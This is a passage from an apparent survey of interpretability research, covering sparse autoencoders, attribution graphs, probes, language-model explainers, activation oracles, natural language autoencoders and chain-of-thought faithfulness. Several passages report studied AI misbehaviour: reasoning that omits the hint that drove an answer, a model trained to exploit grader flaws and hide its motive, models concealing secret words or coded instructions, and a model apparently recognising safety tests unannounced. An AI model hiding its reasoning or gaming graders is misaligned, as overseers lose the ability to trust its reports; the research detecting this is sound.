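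It is also uncertain how many of the features an autoencoder finds belong to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they chose, so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. Three of the four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder than this data, but the 65% for Claude still can't be read as the share of its features that Templeton and colleagues found.

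### From features to computations

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers need to know how some features cause others, not just which features exist. The MLP blocks make this hard to trace, because everything that passes through them goes through polysemantic neurons. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on this problem. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method and tests it on an 18-layer model, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model at the time.

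The method replaces the MLP blocks. An autoencoder rebuilds the same activations that it reads, but a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP block and predicts what comes out, so it can stand in for the block. Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and of every later one:

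predicted output of block L = sum, over all features in layers 1 to L, of (feature's activation × feature's direction for block L)

In an ordinary model, several layers in a row may strengthen the same piece of information. A cross-layer transcoder can represent this with a single feature, while separate transcoders for each layer would produce a chain of near-identical features. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

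The result, called a replacement model, is a rough imitation of the original. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers therefore correct the replacement for each prompt they want to explain. They run the original model on the prompt and record the transcoder's error at each layer and word. They then add these errors to the replacement and fix its attention patterns at the values recorded from the original. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as Claude, but only for that prompt.

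With attention fixed, each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, from the words of the prompt and from the errors. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, where each arrow shows how much one feature adds to another. A full graph is too big to read, so software removes the parts with little influence on the answer, typically cutting the number of features by a factor of ten. A researcher then looks at what each remaining feature responds to and groups similar ones by hand.

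### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* begins with a simple example. Claude has to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answers "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or it could have worked out the state first. According to the graph, the main steps are:

- The word "Dallas" activates features for Texas.
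- The words "capital" and "state" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital city.
- The Texas features and the capital features together activate a group that raises the probability of "Austin".

A weaker arrow also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas". So Claude seems to work out the answer in two steps while relying partly on a memorised association.

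The graph describes the patched replacement, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the capital features, Claude stopped answering with a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". With Georgia features, it answered "Atlanta". This is good evidence that Claude uses a representation of the state, because swapping the state features would not have affected a purely memorised link from Dallas to Austin. The experiments are somewhat imprecise, since the researchers often had to change features by more than their normal activation to get an effect, probably because the transcoder captures only part of each mechanism.

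Another graph shows Claude planning a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. A third graph, for 36 + 59, has one path that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When someone asks Claude how it did the sum, it describes the school method of carrying the one.

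### How much a graph explains

The examples described above are the successful cases. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and that even then a graph captures only a small part of what the model does. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, and people routinely give Claude documents thousands of times as long as that prompt.

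Some of what is missing shows up in the graph as errors. The patched model agrees with Claude only because researchers added back whatever the transcoder got wrong. An arrow from an error to a feature shows that the error affected the feature, but nobody knows what the error represents. If the most important arrows come from errors, the graph doesn't usefully explain Claude's output.

Another gap isn't visible in the graph. The method copies the attention patterns from the original model, so it can show what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to one word instead of another. On a multiple-choice question, that reason is most of what one would like to know. The graph shows that the model copied the letter B, but not why it attended to B. Lieberum and colleagues had run into nearly the same problem in Chinchilla two years earlier.

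*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to fill this gap. A head's attention score is the product of a query and a key. If each is a sum of features, the score expands into a sum over pairs of features, just as (a + b)(c + d) expands into four products, and each pair contributes a share of the score. For a multiple-choice question, a large share might come from a feature for "looking for the correct answer" paired with a feature for "this option is correct".

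An attribution graph is a local explanation, like LIME's account of why a classifier labelled one photograph "wolf", but it goes much deeper because it describes steps inside the model that researchers can test. The features also apply to other prompts, so someone who has identified a Texas feature in one graph will recognise it in the next. But the arrows hold for one prompt only, since another prompt would produce other attention patterns and activate other features. The researchers gained depth and moved to a much larger model, but gave up most of the coverage of inputs that Nanda and colleagues had for modular addition, or that Wang and colleagues had for 15 templates. Even with a graph of how Claude answers one question about Dallas, we can only guess that it answers questions about other cities the same way until someone draws more graphs.

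One could instead ignore prompts and calculate the connection between every pair of features directly from the weights. *Circuit Tracing* calls these connections virtual weights, and they are the same for every input. Superposition affects them too. In the triangle, when an early layer writes A into the two stored numbers and a later layer reads B from them, the connection from A to B is −0.5, even if A and B are unrelated and never appear in the same text. With millions of features in a residual stream of thousands of numbers, there are vast numbers of these accidental connections, and some are large enough to look meaningful.

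Turner, Wu and Batson studied this problem in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). They define interference weights as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic had noticed that many virtual weights link features that are never active together in millions of tokens, but had no further evidence that these were interference. Turner and colleagues therefore returned to a one-layer transformer, where they could score each connection by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps. If researchers could reliably identify interference, they could delete it and read the remaining weights as a description that holds for every prompt. This work still needed a one-layer model, as Bricken and colleagues' work had three years earlier.

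### Tests against simpler methods

By 2025, other researchers wanted to know whether learned features were better at any practical task than tools that needed less computation. The natural comparison was the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to separate labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. Fitting a probe takes seconds on an ordinary computer once the activations are available, while training a large autoencoder takes a great deal of computation.

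Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared linear probes with classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The important test used kinds of prompt that weren't in the training examples, because a detector that works only on familiar attacks isn't much use. Linear probes did almost perfectly. Classifiers that used about 20 autoencoder features fitted the training examples but did distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompt, even though a classifier built on a feature for "harmful request" might be expected to depend less on accidents of wording. Training autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, and by December 2025 it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering in general, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*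 explains.

Harmful intent is a single task, and an unlucky choice of autoencoder could have produced the same result. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested 113 datasets, concentrating on conditions in which features should be most useful: few examples, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. With plenty of clean data, a probe can find a good direction without features, but with ten examples, a ready-made list of meaningful directions should narrow the search.

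Given enough datasets, any method will beat its rivals on some of them by luck, so Kantamneni and Engels asked whether a researcher who already picks the most promising of several simple methods for each dataset would do better with autoencoder features as an extra option. They found no consistent improvement. Simple methods were also about as good as features at exposing spurious correlations and badly labelled data, which had seemed to be a strength of features. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that "we really wanted SAEs to win!" and describe being repeatedly fooled by promising results until they found a strong enough baseline.

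Part of the explanation may be that an autoencoder loses information. A probe can use everything in the activations, including the roughly one third of the variance that the Claude 3 Sonnet features did not explain. A concept may also be spread over dozens of narrow features, like the hundred versions of "the", so a classifier restricted to a few of them captures only part of the concept.

Defenders of learned features reply that detecting known concepts was never their best use. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to think of the concept first, whereas an autoencoder lists concepts that nobody specified in advance. The best example from the Claude papers is rhyme planning. The researchers had expected Claude to pick a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line, so they would not have trained a probe for planning. They changed their minds when they found "rabbit" features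 at the start of the line. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the paper on the 113 datasets, acknowledges that its results can't rule out benefits on other tasks.

The reply is reasonable, but features still need to be compared with simpler methods. Finding spurious correlations is a kind of discovery, and simple methods matched the features there. Treating features as tools for discovery also makes success harder to measure. A detector has an error rate, but a tool that suggests hypotheses can only be judged by how many turn out to be true and whether someone would have thought of them anyway. The quarter of prompts that gave satisfying insight is about the closest thing to such a measure, and it is the researchers' opinion of their own work.

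### The method in 2026

Groups from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have published replications and extensions of attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap wrote in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that most interpretability tools still rely on learned features, other directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in words, and that few use neurons. They think the field gave up on neurons too soon. Arora and colleagues agree, having found that circuits built from MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from autoencoder features.

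Anthropic's recent work on features has been smaller in scale than the papers of 2024 and 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. A feature can have a clear label, based on the texts that activate it, and still not change behaviour when amplified. The June update described autoencoders that work on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation instead of one token at a time. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not like finished papers. The company has also developed other ways of reading activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the list of features with a written description,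 and used this method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, announced that Anthropic's team had changed direction. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how those interact, a programme that led from the one-layer model to the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and finding its cause. Lindsey justifies the shift mostly by its urgency, since newer Claude models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning and AI systems have broken into real computer systems. Full decomposition is no longer the team's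 main goal, though the post doesn't call the earlier programme a failure.

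## Language models as explainers of models and datasets

People needed a few hours to understand one of Anthropic's attribution graphs, and someone had to work out what each feature responded to. In 2024, Singh and colleagues had proposed that language models do much of the explaining. Earlier methods mostly produce outputs such as heat maps, whereas a language model answers in sentences, and a user who doesn't understand can ask a follow-up question such as "Why didn't you answer with (A)?" In interviews that Singh and colleagues cite, doctors and policymakers strongly preferred explanations they could discuss.

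Research on circuits and features tries to explain more of a model, while Singh and colleagues wanted to widen the range of questions people can ask and the things they can ask about. Their two research priorities were interactive explanation, in which each answer can lead to a more specific question, and dataset explanation, in which someone gives a language model a table or a set of documents and asks what patterns the data contains.

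They also named two obstacles. The first is that language models hallucinate, meaning they give fluent explanations that have no basis in the evidence. The second is that language models are hard to inspect, because they are too large for anyone to examine part by part, costly to run, and often available only through a text interface that hides the weights. A language model used to explain another is just as hard to inspect.

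### GPT-4 describes 307,200 neurons

The first large test had come a year before the proposal. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method has three steps:

- Describe: the researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and show GPT-4 the 20 that most strongly activate a neuron. GPT-4 writes a description, such as "days of the week".
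- Simulate: GPT-4 gets the description, without the neuron's real activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of some text.
- Score: the researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Here is an invented example with six tokens:

| | Closed | Monday | and | Friday | until | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
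| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "days and months" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With a for the real activations, s for the simulated ones and bars for averages, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²]

The description "days of the week" has a score of 80/√(62 × 133.3), or 0.88. Adding months to the description raises the score to 0.93. A perfect score of 1 requires the predictions to rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations. The first description scores well even though it misses one of the three words that activate the neuron.

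The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI said most of these neurons weren't very interesting. Scores improved when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them, but people still wrote better descriptions.

According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), scores rose slowly as the explainer grew but fell steeply as the explained model grew. Some of the difficulty of explaining neurons may come from their having several meanings. Bills and colleagues also started from random directions in one layer's activations and repeatedly adjusted each direction to fit its description better. These directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But because the directions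 were adjusted to match their descriptions, the higher score doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses them.

### High scores for wrong descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, retested 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. The neurons were active on only 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only half of the phrases that activated them fitted. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, a higher score didn't mean a more accurate description.

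Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen. Each score came from ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to 2000. The mistake lowers the score only if 2001 appears in one of the passages. If 1% of passages contain 2001, all five random ones will lack it 95% of the time (0.99⁵), so the half-wrong description will usually get a perfect score.

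Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as described. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it has for a different year should change the answer. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons in the way their descriptions suggested. OpenAI had acknowledged that its descriptions covered only what activates a neuron, not what effect the activation has. For example, a neuron that responds to full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences.

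Researchers still use written descriptions of small parts of models. In 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model write rules for single weights, and a Goodfire study described neurons in much larger models.

### Explainers that run experiments

GPT-4 could use only the passages it was given, so it couldn't test whether the neuron for Wednesdays also responded to Thursdays. Later systems can run such tests. Atkinson and Feucht describe one called MAIA, an agent that studies neurons in image models. It can look up the images that most activate a neuron, generate new images or edit existing ones, and check how the neuron responds. For artificial neurons with known functions, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people.

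Agents now do similar work on language models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes one, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that explains the parts of a circuit one at a time. In each round, it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and picks the next experiments, giving its reasons. It can check which words a component promotes, where an attention head attends, and what changes after an intervention. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), one agent finds autoencoder features that distinguish categories of text, and another explains them and tests the explanations.

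Language model agents that explain other models can be tested on circuits that people have already explained, such as the one for names in GPT-2. But it is hard to tell how much a correct answer depends on the agent's experiments, because the agent may have seen the published explanation in its training data.

### Explaining a dataset

Proposing a pattern and then testing it also works on a dataset. In iPrompt, one of the methods Singh and colleagues review, the explanation is an instruction to a language model. Suppose a dataset has three rows: 2 and 7 give 9, 5 and 2 give 7, and 4 and 6 give 10. Two candidate instructions are "add 2 to the larger number" and "add the numbers". A language model follows each instruction on every row. The first instruction gives 8 instead of 10 on the third row, while the second gives the right answer on all three, so iPrompt keeps the second.

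Testing an instruction by how well it predicts the data prevents the model from inventing a pattern, because an instruction that doesn't fit the data will predict badly. The test can still go wrong if the model can't carry out a correct instruction. A rule that fits three rows may also fail on the fourth, so it makes sense to keep some rows back for a final test.

Another method has a language model read the curves of an additive model, like the one for pneumonia. The language model receives each curve as a list of numbers, describes its shape and uses background knowledge of the subject to point out anything surprising. In the pneumonia study, doctors had to supply that knowledge when they objected that asthma shouldn't lower the risk of death. Anyone can check the description against the curve. But if the language model adds that asthmatics do better because hospitals send them to intensive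 care, someone has to check that explanation against other records, because the curve can't confirm it.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why such explanations need to be tested. The researchers collected hypotheses about how the behaviour of AI agents had changed between early and late training. The hypotheses came from a language model's summaries, from single autoencoder features and from groups of related features. The researchers then tested whether each one helped to tell early samples from late ones. Experts had rated the summaries highest, but only 21% of the hypotheses from them passed, compared with 45% from single features and 90% (26 of 29) from groups of features. One hypothesis that passed was about agents adopting the persona of Napoleon, with royal titles. The results fit Singh and colleagues' earlier warning that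 people's opinion of an explanation is a poor measure of its value.

### Models that put activations into words

Researchers have also trained language models to take another model's activations as input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert an activation into a prompt at a placeholder token and follow it with a question in plain English, such as whether the original text was positive. They trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activation.

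The main tests used models with secrets. Twenty of them had learned to give hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On models that follow a hidden coded instruction, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than a method that doesn't look inside the model, in which researchers start a sentence like "The secret is" in the user's turn and let the model finish it.

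Training an oracle requires answers that someone already knows, but training a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in auditing Claude Opus 4.6, does not. The autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a few short passages of English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from those passages alone. The pair is trained to bring the reconstruction close to the original, and the trained versions recover 60% to 80% of the variance. This objective doesn't require the English to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train the first copy on summaries written by Claude, then penalise it for drifting too far from that style.

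The method helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. For one prompt that mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to Russian even before that word appeared, and long before the model wrote any Russian. They suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

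In Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, estimated a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its activations than with the text itself. Its activations therefore seem to contain information that is missing from its direct answers.

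But a describer is also a language model, so its descriptions may come from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older ways of putting activations into words. A common benchmark consists of questions about facts, such as the currency of the country mentioned in the text. A trained describer with access to Llama 3's activations got 64% right on average, but so did the same model when given only the text. Success on that benchmark therefore doesn't show that the describer got any information from the activations.

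Li and colleagues then trained a target model on facts about invented people who weren't in the describer's training data. With made-up names and attributes, both methods got 0% right. They also trained the describer, but not the target, on the facts. The describer then gave the "right" answer between 12% and 45% of the time, although the target's activations couldn't have contained it. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. Newer describers may be better, since Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles can recover biographical facts that were trained into a model but don't appear in the prompt.

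### When models explain themselves

The simplest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Claude's explanation of its own arithmetic, that it had carried the one, didn't match its attribution graph. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how often written reasoning leaves out what drove the answer.

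Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an authority favours a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, it might say yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. If it supports each answer with a plausible argument, at least one of the arguments can't be the real reason. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely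 faithful.

Another test is to change a model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same despite a mistake inserted in one step, the model probably didn't depend on that step. The results vary with the model and the task. One comparison found reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only one kind of hint, which tested whether models defer to the user. Reasoning can also be accurate in what it includes but omit the factor that mattered most.

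### Checking an explanation without trusting the explainer

A good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests claims that some feature of a prompt causes some behaviour by editing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes. A predictor has to guess the result beforehand. The predictor did as well with only the conversation transcript as with any of three tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders. The tools still gave no advantage after the researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each one.

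The tools had helped with models that researchers had trained to have a narrow hidden trait. For ordinary behaviour, their output nearly always mentioned both the feature and the behaviour but seldom connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims that turned out to be right. The predictor had to infer the connection, which it could also do from the transcript alone.

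Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that rebuilding an activation from a description shows only that the description identifies the activation. A passport number identifies a person without describing them, and a sentence can likewise identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

Bazzani and Mossing found that the autoencoder kept getting better at rebuilding activations during training, but after the first 100 rounds its descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind an answer in mathematics. They made the descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims about the text and penalising false ones in a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

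Intervention gives better evidence than rebuilding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description at the end of the first line of the carrot rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the old and new descriptions into activations and added the difference to Claude's own activation at that point. About half the time, Claude's second line then ended in "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Claude nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Claude give odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't contain the word "odd", so it can't have worked just by making that word more likely.

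Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but they point out that it might represent the instructions rather than the belief about rewards that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest. Both readings predict the same result, so the experiment can't show which is correct.

It also helps if the judge is independent of the explainer. Singh and colleagues warn that a language model may rate its own output too highly, and in the GPT-2 XL study, GPT-4 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions used to score them. In an autoencoder where one half describes activations in text and the other rebuilds them from that text, the halves train together, so they could develop a private code that people misread as ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. The second half rebuilt the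 activations nearly as well from the altered text, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Researchers can also test an explainer on cases where they know the answer. Atkinson and Feucht describe such a test of SASC, a method that summarises the phrases that most strongly activate a part of a model. On artificial functions with known descriptions, SASC found the right description 88% of the time, and about 67% of the time under harder conditions, such as added noise. However, these functions were designed to have short descriptions, and a real neuron may not have one.

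### An opaque explainer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their describer is a black box. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given statement, and the describer might add its own conclusions. Its descriptions contain many false claims about the text. General themes are more often right than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no comparable record for checking claims about what Claude inferred or intended.

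An opaque explainer is still useful when people can check its explanations by other means. Once the researchers had found the untranslated answers in the training data, they no longer needed to know how the describer had arrived at "Russian". An opaque explainer is less useful when no such check exists. Descriptions suggested that Claude recognised many safety and ability tests as tests, often without saying so. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the descriptions tended to mention testing less, as expected, but this can't establish what Claude believed about any particular prompt.

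Size also remains an obstacle, because the describer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Reading every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so people have to choose which activations to examine, and a bad choice can miss important information. In one experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An investigating agent with access to descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the model could discover this motive without seeing the training data, which agents using autoencoder features could not reliably do. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but never the motive behind them.

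## Neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Only about 1.7% counted as interpretable, even by the researchers' most generous measure. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now blames weak tools and older models for that result. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he argues that most neurons have a function people can name, so researchers can study a network directly instead of first training an autoencoder to untangle it. He calls the essay informal and its main claim a working hypothesis.

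People may be able to describe single neurons without being able to describe how the neurons work together, and even good descriptions of both may not let anyone predict what a model will do. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns single neurons.

### The cat-and-car neuron revisited

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, the 2014 image classifier with the neuron for cats and cars. Researchers often studied such neurons with artificial images that an algorithm adjusts to activate the neuron as much as possible. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, the training photographs included so many cats and dogs that the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur, which made the neuron look like an animal detector. With a better-constrained algorithm, Cammarata's team concluded that the neuron detects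 V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water all activate it, while round objects such as balls and wheels reduce its activation.

The other famous example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah concluded that the network stored the car feature across unrelated neurons and that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. Leiphone reports that the supposed dog neurons respond to any object that faces the camera and looks symmetrical, which includes many cars.

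Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. To find out why, Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements that developers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. This made 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, so a shortage of neurons can't be the whole reason the original layer was so hard to interpret.

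He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. In an extreme case described by Leiphone, Cammarata shrank one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons had a clear role, which would not be expected if networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features together. One neuron for curves and rings, for example, replaced ten earlier neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

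This is good evidence against superposition in that layer, but harder tests are possible. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features began to overlap only as they became rare, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. Text contains many rare features, so a language model is a better place to look for superposition.

### How a neuron acquires several meanings

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first detects one narrow feature and then comes to detect related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

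Under recursive generalization, a neuron's meanings are related, so a researcher who knows one can use it to look for the others, which isn't possible under superposition.

But a chain of associations can connect almost any two things. One example in Leiphone's report goes from rapeseed flowers to broccoli through dogs in fields of flowers. People who see only the finished neuron could invent a similar chain for an arbitrary mixture. Copies of a model saved during training provide a better test, because they show whether the neuron responded to "diy" before it responded to "do it yourself". Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked.

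### Counting a neuron's jobs

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In older networks, neurons turned negative values into zero, but Qwen, Llama and many other recent models use neurons that can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Such a neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, called "gate" and "up", and combines them:

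activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If the gate is 3, the activation is 5.7 when up is 2 and −5.7 when up is −2. If the gate is −3, the activation is less than 0.3 in size for either value of up. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to the stream. A negative activation subtracts what a positive one would add, so it makes sense to look for a separate function for each sign.

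Counting poles rather than neurons makes a model look somewhat cleaner. A neuron with one job at each pole counts as two successes in the audit, although it arguably has two jobs. If 90% of poles have a single job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole.

The figures also depend on how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include stories about other voyages and technologies of the period, such as steam engines. Suppose its activation is 10 for the Titanic, 4 for other voyages and 2 for steam engines. An auditor will find one job with a cutoff of 5, two related jobs with a cutoff of 3, and three with a cutoff of 1. When Cammarata looked more closely at some small samples, counting only strong activations, about 97% of the poles weren't arbitrary mixtures. He warns against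 relying on any single score, since the result also depends on choices such as whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing.

Errors in the tool can also make a neuron look worse than it is. The automated audit flagged some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated because it examined only the preceding text. On closer inspection, the neuron was often active when the model was predicting "boat" as the next word.

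### How much the weak activations matter

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable only if they have little effect. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The neurons in such a model are divided into groups called experts, and a small router chooses a few experts for each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

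Tigges and colleagues also traced what the strong activations do. Each time a neuron is active, certain earlier neurons drive it and certain later ones use its output. They grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some were truly polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

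AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It could also predict the neuron's activation token by token. When Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and put the predicted activations in its place, they undid 73% of the damage that they could have undone. This worked for strong activations.
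- The descriptions were good enough for writing new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

These tests go well beyond the 2023 study, which scored most descriptions on ten passages. The 95% figure is the least impressive of the three, because random text is easy to rule out. A description that mistakenly said the Colorado neuron responds to any American state would still do well, since most random passages mention no state. Restoring the neuron's effect is harder, because the prediction has to be right about individual tokens and roughly right about strength.

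### Larger models use more neurons

Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. But the companion study measured the minimum number of neurons needed in only one model, which has 35 billion parameters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured the fewest neurons the model can keep on each token without its loss rising by more than 2.9%.

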